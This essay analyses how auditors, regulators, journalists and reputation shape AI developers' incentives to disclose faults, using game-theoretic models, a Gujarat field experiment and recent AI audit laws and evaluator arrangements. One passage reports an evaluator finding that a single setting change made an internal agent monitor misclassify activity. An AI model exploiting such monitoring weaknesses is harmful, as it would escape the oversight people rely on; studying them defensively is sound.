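Once companies have learned to match their conduct to the regulator's effort, a regulator that has stopped investing has no reason to start again. It would lose 1 however large the bounty, because companies would become safe before it caught anyone. In the simulations by Bova and colleagues, companies under a bounty scheme behaved just as they would have with no private regulators.

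This result depends on companies being able to see the regulator's effort. If they had to guess it, a bounty could make some investment in detection worthwhile, but only while some companies stayed unsafe. With a bounty of 3, investing would be worthwhile only if more than 56% of companies were unsafe, and with a bounty of 10, only if more than 17% were. AI developers probably don't have to guess, since they give an auditor access, answer its questions and can often see which tests it runs.

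The same problem would presumably arise if an overseer paid auditors for each concealed fault they found. An auditor would earn nothing from a candid developer and the most where concealment was common. Bova and colleagues add that regulators might exaggerate or invent violations to earn bounties, especially when companies were mostly safe. They also warn against making regulators and companies adversaries, because many advocates of AI safety work inside the companies. A rating system can also amount to a bounty if the auditors that report the most violations get the best ratings and therefore the most work.

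### Paying for deterrence

A vigilant incentive pays a regulator for good detection even when there are no unsafe companies to catch. If companies are safe only when the regulator invests in good detection, a regulator that invests earns 0.2, while one that doesn't misses unsafe companies and loses its payment. The payment therefore only has to exceed the extra cost of good detection, which is 1 here. It would have to be somewhat larger if regulators that didn't invest sometimes caught unsafe companies by luck, because they would then keep the payment.

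In the simulations, this scheme led many regulators to invest and made companies safer in the dilemma zone, where companies are better off if all are safe but imitation favours unsafe development. Some regulators still didn't invest. When companies are safe out of habit, a careless regulator earns 1.2 and a careful one only 0.2, so regulators relax and unsafe development can return.

A larger payment would make regulators more careful, but it would also increase over-regulation. If the payment were above about 2.8, a regulator would profit from investing even if companies stayed unsafe. It would then slow down companies where, by the model's measure, they should be taking risks. Bova and colleagues find that a government regulator with the same detection rate would stop all unsafe development in the dilemma zone but cause much more over-regulation outside it. Private regulators stop investing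 where they cannot deter anyone, which Bova and colleagues count as an advantage. This advantage shrinks if AI accidents harm the public, and they accept that over-regulation is no longer an important concern once that harm is large enough.

The scheme also requires the government to find out what regulators have missed. In the model, it always does. Suppose instead that it discovers only a share $q$ of the failures (an extension that is not in the paper). When companies are safe only if the regulator invests, a careless regulator keeps its payment with probability $1-q$. With a payment of $g$, investing pays only if:

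$$g - 1 > g(1-q), \qquad \text{or} \qquad gq > 1$$

If the government discovers one failure in four, the payment has to exceed 4 instead of 1. The government therefore needs its own sources of information, such as a second auditor, employees who come forward, or investigations after accidents. Bova and colleagues agree that it would have to keep monitoring AI companies itself.

Vigilant incentives could also give auditors a reason to conceal information. An auditor that realises it overlooked a serious fault would lose money by admitting it, and the developer would probably prefer silence too. An overseer could reduce this problem by being lenient with auditors that report their own mistakes, as it might be with developers. Bova and colleagues mention two other obstacles: regulators might collude with companies, and few firms may want a business in which one missed violation could ruin them.

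### Users who watch the regulator

Users can also give regulators a reason to be careful. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) presents an evolutionary model in which users choose whether to trust and use an AI system, developers choose whether to comply with safety rules, and regulators choose whether to enforce them. This model, too, covers whether developers act safely, not whether they disclose information.

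With the values from their simulations in which enforcement is cheap, the payoffs when users trust the system are:

| Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Complies | Doesn't enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Is unsafe | Enforces | 4ε | 2.5 | 3 |
| Is unsafe | Doesn't enforce | 4ε | 4 | 4 |

The symbol ε is the fraction of the normal benefit that users get from an unsafe system. It is positive if users still gain from unsafe AI and negative if unsafe AI does them more harm than good. The regulator receives funding of 4 only if users adopt the system. If users don't adopt it, they get nothing, but developers still pay to comply and regulators to enforce.

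A regulator always does better by not enforcing, since it then gets 4 instead of 3.5 or 3. Punishing developers more heavily doesn't change this, because the regulator gains nothing from the punishment. Without enforcement, developers are unsafe, and users adopt unsafe AI if ε is positive and avoid AI if ε is negative.

Alalawi and colleagues first try rewarding regulators that catch unsafe developers, which is a form of bounty. With a reward of 2, a regulator that doesn't enforce the rules gets a payoff of 4, while one that does gets 5 if the developer is unsafe and 3.5 if it is compliant. If all users trust the system, the regulator gains from enforcing only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. Enforcement and unsafe development can then rise and fall in cycles. In the simulations, rewards produced some safe development when unsafe AI was still worth using, but no user trust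 when unsafe AI was harmful.

The second remedy is to let users see each regulator's reputation and refuse AI systems under regulators that don't enforce the rules. A careless regulator then gets nothing instead of 4, while a careful one gets 3.5 even if every developer complies. Like a vigilant incentive, this works because the regulator loses income by being careless and can earn it without any violations. When enforcement was cheap, the simulations led to trust, enforcement and safe development, whether or not unsafe AI harmed users.

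Conditional trust is not enough to make a regulator enforce the rules when enforcement is expensive. If enforcement costs 5 instead of 0.5, it costs more than the 4 that the regulator receives when users adopt AI. Conditional trust can even leave users worse off, because they refuse unsafe systems that would still have been of some use. Enforcement could well be expensive for frontier AI, since evaluators need costly computing power and compete with developers for specialists. Alalawi and colleagues recommend that governments build their own expertise and subsidise promising evaluators.

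In practice, regulators' income depends less on public trust than it does in the model. A government evaluator funded from the state budget doesn't automatically lose money when people stop using AI. A bad reputation would hurt a private auditor paid by developers only if the developers' customers cared about it.

Users also need to know which regulators are reliable, so they would have to find out who evaluated a model and how well. Alalawi and colleagues suggest that governments register models, so that users can match evaluations to systems, and that they ask evaluators to publish their planned tests in advance. Publishing the plans would make selective disclosure harder, because readers would notice if a planned test had no result. Academics and commentators could help explain which evaluations deserve trust.

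Even well-informed users should keep checking. *Trust or Check?* defines trust as monitoring a partner less often, which saves money when the partner is reliable. It finds that if users trust developers completely, developers can shift growing risks onto them.

### Language models play the game

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues had language models play the same game. In each run, three copies of one model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral AI's Mistral Large, played the user, the developer and the regulator. Each copy read a description of the game and its payoffs, then chose without communicating with the others.

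In single-round games, GPT-4o and Mistral Large reacted in opposite ways when users could make their trust depend on the regulator's reputation. With this conditional trust, GPT-4o became more trusting as a user and more compliant in the other roles, even when enforcement costs were high and the evolutionary model predicts that conditional trust will fail. Mistral Large mostly chose trust, compliance and enforcement when trust was unconditional. With conditional trust, it chose distrust, unsafe development and no enforcement, even when enforcement costs were low and the evolutionary model predicts that conditional trust will succeed.

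Repeating the game for ten rounds changed the results again. With GPT-4o, developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so over time. With Mistral Large, cooperation fell at first and then recovered. The researchers also gave individual players personalities, such as a strict regulator or a user who likes taking risks. All of those games used conditional trust, and most ended in distrust, unsafe development and no enforcement.

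These results are weak evidence about human regulators. The models had no budget or career at stake, and they may have been repeating opinions about regulation from their training data, which is one explanation Buscemi and colleagues suggest. Both models are also much older than the leading models of late 2026. The experiment is more informative about using AI in regulation. Two models can reach opposite decisions from the same payoffs, so an agency should test a model carefully before delegating enforcement to it.

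### What happened when auditors stopped working for their clients

Stronger evidence comes from a field experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Real auditors chose between true and false reports, so the experiment is closer to disclosure than the models are.

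Gujarat required industrial plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Despite these rules, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type in the study.

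The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. For about half of them, chosen at random, it changed the system in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
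- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible and attracted little attention. Auditors in the reformed system were 23 percentage points less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant, an 80% reduction.

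The reform seems to have changed how auditors behaved, not just which auditors did the work. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at plants in the reformed system. So an auditor's honesty depended heavily on who had hired it and whether anyone would check its work.

Plants in the reformed system responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so these plants had the most to lose from accurate reports. Truthful audits might have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had not been willing to punish the violations they revealed.

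The reform had no statistically significant effect on how many plants submitted audits. Around 30% of plants in the study submitted none in a given year. Some of these claimed the rule did not apply to them, and others had closed or risked a penalty. Better incentives for auditors thus made the submitted reports more honest but did not bring in plants that avoided the system.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. Without re-checks, auditors could have kept the higher fee and taken bribes. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still have brought in clients. Without an adequate fee, honest auditors could not have afforded to take the measurements. The researchers also found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy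 brought a further improvement in the second year.

The reformed system resembled a vigilant incentive more than a bounty. Auditors received most of their pay whatever they found, but they earned less if they were inaccurate. The penalty was modest, since the least accurate auditors still earned two-thirds as much as the most accurate. But auditors also risked losing future work, and re-checks made repeated lying risky. If each false reading had an independent 20% chance of being re-checked, an auditor that submitted ten had an 89% chance of having at least one re-checked.

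These conditions would be harder to reproduce for frontier AI. If five developers each had one audit a year, re-checking 20% of audits would mean repeating only one. An overseer would do better to re-check a sample of the tests within every audit. Random assignment would also help less if there were only a few qualified auditors, and an overseer might hesitate to disqualify a careless auditor it could not replace. Pollution is also easier to measure than the risks of an AI model. A second team can repeat a test for a known dangerous capability, but it is harder to judge whether the auditor missed a test it should have run.

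### Who chooses and pays the auditors of AI developers?

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, requires large frontier developers to retain an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. The developer therefore hires its own auditor, as in the old Gujarat arrangement. If it can also choose a different one the following year, auditors will have a reason to be lenient, even if neither side mentions it.

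The audits are still a substantial addition to the reporting duties in other states. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires them. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The law also sets requirements for auditors' access and for the reporting, retention and publication of results, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). These rules should help auditors look closely, but they do less to motivate them to do so.

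A compliance audit may also reveal little about danger. The law requires developers to write, publish and implement a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If a developer wrote a weak framework that met the legal requirements and then followed it, an auditor could truthfully report that the developer had complied.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Illinois could use the time before audits begin to borrow from the Gujarat reform. For instance, developers could pay into a common fund, and a state office could assign the auditors and pay a second team to repeat some of their tests.

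A public registry of AI auditors, which California legislators proposed in 2025, could help customers and regulators learn which auditors were reliable, as the model by Alalawi and colleagues requires. But if developers still chose and paid the auditors, a registry that recorded only qualifications would not remove the auditors' conflict of interest.

Auditors under the White House accord will have little reason to look closely if the companies choose and pay them and nobody checks their work. The accord sets no penalties, so even if a thorough auditor reported a broken promise, the company might face no consequences.

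### Evaluators inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a more intrusive form of oversight, in which independent evaluators work inside a developer with employee-like access to its systems, staff and documents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting such evaluators with ongoing access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators similar access.

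Two assessments of this kind had already taken place. In March 2026, a staff member from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic testing some of the systems that monitor its internal AI agents. METR found several previously unknown weaknesses. For example, changing a single software setting made the monitoring system misclassify an agent's activity, which greatly reduced the chance that anyone would monitor it. METR said this flaw would have been very hard to notice without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems, so the access helped.

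In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the break-in at Hugging Face from inside OpenAI. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, after OpenAI agreed to further visits to resolve questions about early versions of their report. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

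Both assessments were narrow and temporary, and they came before the chief executives' promises. They show that evaluators can find important problems from inside a company, but not that a company will keep giving them access after repeated bad news. As long as embedded assessments are voluntary, developers can also choose when to invite evaluators. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may prefer to invite them when they expect favourable findings.

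Control over publication also matters. The terms of the OpenAI investigation allowed the company to redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work's scope and terms. Amodei has proposed a narrower power to redact. A developer could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or commercially sensitive details and other parties' confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep editorial control, say when redactions affect their conclusions and publish detailed reports at least every three months. Some agreements could include an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings. Charnock and colleagues accept that this might encourage developers to take part, but it would also let them hide the worst results.

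Evaluators who spend years inside a company may come to identify with its staff or hope for a job there. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating them, or having other evaluators outside the company review their work. They also suggest a waiting period before an evaluator can join the developer or a competitor, similar to the one-year restriction on some senior bank examiners in the United States. Evaluators should avoid significant commercial ties to the developers they assess, and should not accept payment from those developers that depends on the findings. A vigilant incentive, which pays evaluators for finding problems, would therefore have to come from a government or an independent fund.

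The evaluators also need someone to report their concerns to. METR's public report on its work at Anthropic describes no formal procedure for what would have happened if the company had refused to fix the weaknesses, although Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious ones. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators take serious or unresolved concerns to the developer's board or another oversight body, and to government when other channels have failed. Without a route to government, evaluators could find information an overseer needs and be unable to pass it on.

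## Does reputation reward candour or punish it?

A developer that publicly discloses a fault loses trust because people learn about the fault. A developer caught hiding the same fault also loses trust for having hidden it. Whether reputation makes disclosure more attractive depends on the size of each loss.

### Bad news and concealment

In the earlier example, disclosing a fault cost a developer 100 ($D$) and the fine for concealment was 1 ($F$), so the developer disclosed only if it was at least 99% sure that the fault would come out. If people who discover the concealment also withdraw trust worth 99 ($R$), the required probability falls to 50%. Now suppose that the fault itself costs the developer another 100 in lost trust, $L$, no matter who reveals it. (These amounts are invented, as are the later variations on them.) Disclosure then pays when:

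$$p \ge \frac{D + L}{D + L + F + R} = \frac{200}{300} \approx 67\%$$

Reputation still helps here, since 67% is well below 99%. With a larger fine, the same two losses make disclosure less likely. If the fine is 300, a developer with no reputation to lose discloses once the chance of detection reaches 25%, while one that faces both losses discloses only once it reaches 33%. In general, reputation makes disclosure more likely only if $R/F$ is greater than $L/D$. Public anger about concealment is therefore most useful where fines are small, as they are in California and New York.

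Cyberattacks on listed American companies give a rough idea of how investors react to disclosure and to concealment. Share prices fell by about 3.6% in the month when outsiders discovered an attack that a company had withheld, compared with 0.7% when the company disclosed the attack itself. But companies tended to withhold the more severe attacks, so only part of the difference can be a penalty for concealment.

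Experiments can separate the two losses more cleanly. Fennis and Stroebe (2014), in *Softening the blow*, gave consumers the same bad news about a company and varied who revealed it. When the company started with a poor reputation, consumers trusted it more and made choices more favourable to it if it had revealed the news itself. For companies with a good reputation, it made no difference who revealed the news. If people judge AI developers in the same way, the developers with the best reputations have the least to gain by disclosing bad news themselves.

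Self-disclosure can also look like a tactic. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) reports that it worked when people were not explicitly aware that the company's message was meant to persuade them. This is a problem for AI developers that publicise alarming results while campaigning for stricter rules.

Routine candour may bring no reward. The University of Vaasa describes research on companies that had to disclose how they manage cybersecurity. Share prices did not respond systematically, analysts did not discuss the subject more, and investors paid no more attention to annual reports. The experts interviewed thought the main effect was inside the companies, which had to write down who was responsible for what. These disclosures described procedures, though, and investors might react more strongly to a specific failure.

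### Whom the harm falls on

Reputation is a much weaker deterrent when a company harms people it doesn't trade with. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, measured how share prices moved when British regulators announced penalties between 2001 and January 2011. The regulators normally announced nothing until a case was over, then published the misconduct and the fine together, so a single price movement reflected the market's whole reaction.

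Reputational losses were nearly nine times as large as the fines on average, but they occurred only when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors. Share prices did not react when it had harmed third parties, for example through money laundering. The losses were also smaller for larger companies and unrelated to the size of the fine, so an overseer cannot assume that a $1 million fine will cause a developer a further $9 million in reputational losses.

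This is a serious problem for frontier AI, because the victims of a cyberattack or a pathogen may never have been customers of the developer whose model helped cause it. The researchers conclude in a column for VoxEU, an economics website, that penalties should be much greater for wrongs against third parties, since reputation does not punish those wrongs. A large enough disaster would presumably frighten customers too, but disclosure could no longer prevent it.

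Companies' own disclosures follow a similar pattern. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had described to American investors. The companies' filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of incidents that damaged society at large, such as harm to democratic processes. American law requires companies to disclose risks that matter to investors, so they must disclose a risk of harm to others only if it is likely to lead to a fine, a lawsuit or lost revenue for the company. The filings come from companies that use AI as well as those that develop it, and they describe kinds of risk, not particular faults.

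*RealHarm* (2025), a collection of failures by language-model applications, found that reputational damage was the most common harm to the companies deploying them. The consequences were severe in about a fifth of those cases, and companies often took the system offline. But the collection includes only failures that became public, so it cannot show how many companies kept quiet and lost nothing.

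### Journalists in place of regulators

News coverage has sometimes changed how technology companies behave. Apple apologised and began asking users for permission after the Guardian reported that its contractors were listening to private Siri recordings. After Vox exposed contract terms that stopped departing OpenAI employees from criticising the company, OpenAI dropped them. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses these examples to introduce an evolutionary model in which there is no government regulator and only the media hold companies to account.

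The model has two populations, creators and users. Creators choose to make safe or unsafe products, but they don't choose whether to disclose anything. Users can adopt every product, refuse every product, or follow the advice of a good or a bad news outlet. The good outlet investigates and correctly identifies a creator's conduct with probability $q$, but users have to pay for it. The bad outlet is free and no more accurate than a coin toss.

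In one of the paper's settings, a safe product is worth 0.4 to a user and an unsafe one costs the user 0.8. A creator earns 0.4 when a user adopts its product and spends 0.2 on safety. The good outlet is right 90% of the time and costs 0.05. The average payoffs, with the user's first in each cell, are:

| User | Creator is safe | Creator is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts everything | 0.4, 0.2 | −0.8, 0.4 |
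| Refuses everything | 0, −0.2 | 0, 0 |
| Follows the good outlet | 0.31, 0.16 | −0.13, 0.04 |
| Follows the bad outlet | 0.2, 0 | −0.4, 0.2 |

Only users who follow the good outlet give creators a reason to be safe. With any other user, a safe creator spends 0.2 and wins no extra custom. If $b$ is what a creator earns from adoption and $c$ is the cost of safety, safety pays when the share of users who follow the good outlet is greater than:

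$$\frac{c}{(2q-1)\,b} = \frac{0.2}{0.8 \times 0.4} = 62.5\%$$

Whether users want to follow the good outlet depends in turn on how many creators are safe. Given the payoffs, paying for good information is worthwhile only when about 30% to 88% of creators are safe. Below that range, users do better to refuse everything, and above it, to adopt everything without paying for information.

Good journalism tends to lose its audience by succeeding. When many users follow the good outlet, creators behave safely, and users stop paying for information they no longer seem to need. Unsafe creators then exploit the trusting users until good information becomes valuable again. In the simulations, safe conduct often rose and fell in this cycle.

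It can also disappear if too few creators are safe at the start. In the setting above, the simulation cycled when half of the creators started out safe, but when only 45% did, it ended with every creator unsafe and every user refusing AI. Creators may abandon safety faster than users turn to the good outlet, and once too few safe products are left, users have no reason to look for them. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting points in a setting where safety cost less and news cost more, and 38.6% of them ended in this collapse. Smaller simulated populations, in which players occasionally tried a new strategy at random, could recover.

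Safe conduct also failed to spread when information was too inaccurate, or when good information or safety cost too much. In the main setting, the limits were about 0.35 for good information and about 0.25 for safety. The higher either cost was, the more accurate the good outlet had to be.

We can infer from the model why disclosure might matter even to careful developers. If concealment made the good outlet right only 75% of the time instead of 90%, the share of users needed in the example above would rise from 62.5% to 100%. Developers would then never gain from being safe, because the public could not tell careful developers from careless ones well enough to reward the careful ones.

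### Watching developers or watching regulators

The outlets in that model never change their behaviour. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) lets commentators, meaning journalists and other opinion leaders, decide whether to investigate. It also adds a regulator, building on Alalawi and colleagues' model of users, developers and regulators. Developers again choose between safe and unsafe conduct.

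Commentators investigate developers in one version of the model and regulators in the other. Users either follow the commentators' advice or never adopt AI. Adoption is worth 4 each to the developer and the regulator, and safety and enforcement each subtract 0.5. The payoffs below assume that commentators investigate thoroughly and users listen. The developers' payoffs also assume that the regulator enforces the rules, and the regulators' payoffs also assume that the developer is safe.

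| Commentators investigate | Safe developer | Unsafe developer | Regulator that enforces | Regulator that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Regulators | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0 |

When commentators investigate developers, unsafe developers lose all their users, so developers choose safety even without enforcement. A regulator then has nobody to catch and receives a payoff of 4 whether or not it makes an effort, so it makes none and saves the 0.5 that effort would take. Good scrutiny by commentators therefore leads regulators to invest less, which does no harm while the commentators remain reliable but leaves nobody to take over if they stop investigating.

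When commentators investigate regulators instead, the outcome is much like that in the model by Alalawi and colleagues when users could see each regulator's reputation. Regulators enforce the rules unless enforcement costs more than they can earn, and developers act safely because they would otherwise be punished.

Commentators also have to find it worthwhile to investigate. One that guesses is wrong half the time in the simulations. If every user follows the advice, investigating pays only if:

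$$0.5\,(b_I + c_w) > c_I$$

Here $b_I$ is the reputation a commentator gains from a correct report, $c_w$ is the reputation it loses from a wrong one, and $c_I$ is the cost of investigating. The gain and the loss together must therefore be at least twice the cost, or ten times the cost if a guess were wrong only 10% of the time. Reputation thus gives commentators less incentive to look for rare faults, even serious ones, because a commentator who declares every model safe will usually be right.

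When accurate reporting isn't worthwhile for commentators, they stop doing it and unsafe development increases. If commentators guess and regulators do nothing, an unsafe developer gets an average payoff of 2 and a safe one only 1.5, because half of the safe developers get a bad report. Users keep following the worthless advice if even unsafe AI is of some use to them. If unsafe AI harms them, they may refuse AI altogether.

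Balabanova and colleagues also had GPT-4o and Mistral Large play the game for a single round. As the theory predicts, commentators investigated when they had enough reputation to gain, and regulators did not enforce the rules when commentators were watching developers. Contrary to the theory, regulators still mostly failed to enforce the rules when commentators were watching them, and developers were unsafe more often than predicted. This difference may be smaller than it looks. In the paper's example prompt, enforcing the rules lowers a regulator's payoff by 5, so a regulator does better not to enforce them whichever group the commentators watch. If every prompt used that figure, the regulators' choices were reasonable.

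### Customers, news and rivals

Both models assume that users can stop using an unsafe developer's products. But a business that has built its software around one developer's model may find it expensive to switch. If 40% of users in the media model could not switch, at most 60% could act on what they read, just below the 62.5% needed to make safety worthwhile for the developer. Users also need a safer alternative, and only a few companies build frontier models.

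The models also assume that errors in the news affect safe and unsafe developers alike. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that real outlets can be biased for or against AI. Disclosure creates a further bias, because journalists learn more about developers that disclose more. Suppose two developers have ten incidents each. One publishes all ten, while the other publishes none and journalists uncover three. Customers who count reported incidents will prefer the secretive developer, so reputation punishes candour even though both developers are equally safe.

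An overseer could correct this by requiring every developer to report to the same standard, and by publishing how many of each developer's incidents became known other than through its own reports. Companies rarely report on themselves now. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies were the source for fewer than 2% of the AI incidents in their study.

Finally, both models assume that one developer's failure doesn't damage the reputation of the others. *Law enforcement spillover effects in the financial sector* (2022) distinguishes indiscriminate contagion, in which people lose trust in every similar company, from informed contagion, in which they learn something about those companies from the news. Informed contagion would be reasonable in AI if, for example, several developers relied on the same kind of safeguard and one found that it didn't work.

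Contagion weakens the incentive to disclose, because a developer caught concealing a fault no longer bears the full loss of trust. If five developers shared these losses equally, the required probability in the opening example would rise from 67% to 85%. Contagion also gives developers a reason to press one another to be honest, but they would first have to know what their rivals were hiding.

### Telling only the overseer

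The simplest way to protect candid developers from bad publicity is to let them disclose in confidence. Allmendinger and colleagues note, for example, that the EU's rules on high-risk AI systems require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public.

The usual objection is that secrecy removes the reputational incentive. This is true only if the overseer also keeps concealment secret. With the amounts from the opening example, the required probability of detection depends on what the public learns:

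| What the public learns | Cost of disclosing | Cost of being caught | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every fault the overseer knows about | 200 | 300 | 67% |
| Only faults that developers concealed | 100 | 300 | 33% |
| Nothing | 100 | 101 | 99% |

The best way to encourage disclosure is therefore to keep voluntary reports confidential and expose developers that hid something. But developers have to believe that their reports will stay confidential. If a developer thought its report had a 50% chance of leaking, disclosure would cost it 150 on average, and the required probability would rise from 33% to 50%.

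Confidentiality can weaken a developer's incentive to prevent faults, even when it succeeds in encouraging disclosure. If the detection probability is 50%, a developer that faces full publicity will conceal its fault and lose 150 on average. If voluntary reports are confidential, it will disclose the fault and lose 100. The overseer learns about the fault, but the developer has a third less to lose from it and so less reason to prevent it. Public disclosure can improve conduct where confidential disclosure may not. Allmendinger and colleagues mention, for instance, that injuries at American mines fell after mine operators had to include safety records in their financial filings.

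Customers also cannot avoid an unsafe product if only the overseer knows it is unsafe. The overseer could publish a verdict without the evidence, or release the details once the developer has fixed the fault. Either would again do some harm to the developer's reputation, though probably less if the developer had already fixed the fault.

Confidentiality also makes it harder to judge the overseer, since the public cannot see which warnings it received and ignored. In the model by Balabanova and colleagues, regulators enforced the rules when commentators could find out whether they were doing so. An overseer that keeps developers' reports secret would therefore need to let another body, such as a legislative committee or an independent auditor with access to the confidential files, inspect its work.

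## Does disclosure last?

An overseer may get most developers to disclose, only for them to stop a few years later. When developers are candid, audits find little, and whoever funds the audits may decide to spend the money elsewhere. Audits then become rare, and developers can again conceal information with little risk of being caught. A model can predict whether disclosure lasts only if it allows both overseers and developers to change their behaviour.

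### Developers and overseers adapt together

No published model appears to combine an overseer, subsidies, reputation and a choice between disclosing and concealing. The closest is the inspection game, in which citizens choose whether to commit a crime and inspectors choose whether to inspect. The version below replaces the citizens with developers, so we can only infer that results about crime apply to it. All its numbers are invented.

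Let $x$ be the share of developers that disclose their faults and $y$ the share of overseers that audit. (With a single overseer, $y$ is the share of developers it audits.) As before, disclosure costs a developer $D$, minus any subsidy $G$, and a developer caught concealing loses $D + F + R$. An audit finds a concealed fault with probability $q$. It costs the overseer $k$, and the overseer gains $B$ if it exposes concealment. Applying the replicator equation to each population gives:

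$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)\,[\,q y (D+F+R) - (D-G)\,]$$

$$\dot{y} = y(1-y)\,[\,qB(1-x) - k\,]$$

The first bracket is what a developer gains by disclosing instead of concealing, and the second is what an overseer gains by auditing instead of trusting. In a mixed equilibrium, both are zero:

$$y^* = \frac{D-G}{q(D+F+R)}, \qquad x^* = 1 - \frac{k}{qB}$$

Suppose $D = 100$, $F = 100$, $R = 50$, $q = 0.8$, $k = 4$ and $B = 20$, with no subsidy. A developer that conceals loses 200 on average if audited, so developers are indifferent between concealing and disclosing when half of overseers audit. An audit brings in 16 on average if the developer is concealing, so overseers are indifferent between auditing and not auditing when a quarter of developers conceal. In equilibrium, therefore, 50% of overseers audit and 75% of developers disclose.

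### Why the shares cycle

Under these equations, the two populations cycle around the equilibrium without settling at it. Suppose that half of developers disclose and half of overseers audit. Concealment is common enough to make auditing worthwhile, so more overseers audit. Concealing then has a lower payoff than disclosing, so disclosure spreads. Once more than 75% of developers disclose, auditing is no longer worthwhile, and fewer overseers audit. When the audit rate drops below 50%, developers start to conceal again, and auditing eventually becomes worthwhile again. The cycle repeats indefinitely, with disclosure moving between 50% and 92% and auditing between 43% and 57%.

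The shares return to exactly where they began because the equations keep the following quantity constant:

$$x^{12}(1-x)^{4}\,y^{100}(1-y)^{100}$$

Over a full cycle, the average shares equal the equilibrium shares. The log odds of disclosure, $\ln(x/(1-x))$, change at a rate equal to the first bracket. They end each cycle where they started, so the bracket must average zero, which requires an average audit rate of 50%. The same reasoning gives an average disclosure rate of 75%. The starting shares and the speed at which each side reacts affect the size of the swings but not the averages.

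Real cycles would be less regular. An overseer that had experienced one cycle might expect the next and keep auditing through the quiet years, which would make the swings smaller.

### What a larger fine changes

Suppose the government doubles the fine to 200. A developer that conceals now loses 280 on average if an overseer audits it, so the equilibrium audit rate falls to 100/280, or 36%. Average disclosure stays at 75%, because it depends on the overseer's payoffs, which the fine does not affect.

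Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, proved this result for drivers who choose whether to speed and police who choose whether to enforce the limit. It holds whenever the police prefer to enforce the law if drivers break it and prefer not to if drivers obey. Tsebelis argued that much of the research on deterrence commits a "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", named after the castaway who acted as if he were alone until he found a footprint. The fallacy is to assign a fixed probability to an opponent's actions, as one would to rain, when the opponent reacts to what others do. The chance of meeting a police officer, for example, depends on how many people have been speeding.

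Tsebelis found that rewards for good behaviour have the same limitation. In the disclosure game, a subsidy of 40 lowers the equilibrium audit rate from 50% to 30% and leaves average disclosure at 75%. Fines and subsidies still save money on audits. With the doubled fine, for example, the overseer spends an average of 1.4 per developer instead of 2.

Both policies can look much better at first than they turn out to be. If the shares are at 75% and 50% when the fine doubles, disclosure rises above 99%. Overseers then find almost nothing and cut back until only 23% of them audit, and disclosure falls as low as 19% before they respond. Police crackdowns on drug markets have shown a milder version of this pattern, having a real effect at first that commonly fades.

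Tsebelis expected the two sides to settle at the new equilibrium after some adjustment, even if they only copied whatever worked better. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) shows that large populations that copy in this way circle the equilibrium instead. The long-run averages still support Tsebelis, but a government could wait a long time before behavior averages out.

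Anything that makes audits more worthwhile for the overseer raises average disclosure. If the cost of an audit halves to 2, or the gain from exposing concealment doubles to 40, average disclosure rises to 88%. Raising that gain amounts to paying a bounty, with the problems that bounties bring. If audits find every fault instead of 80% of them, average disclosure rises to 80%. In this model, a grant for better testing tools would therefore raise disclosure more in the long run than a larger fine would.

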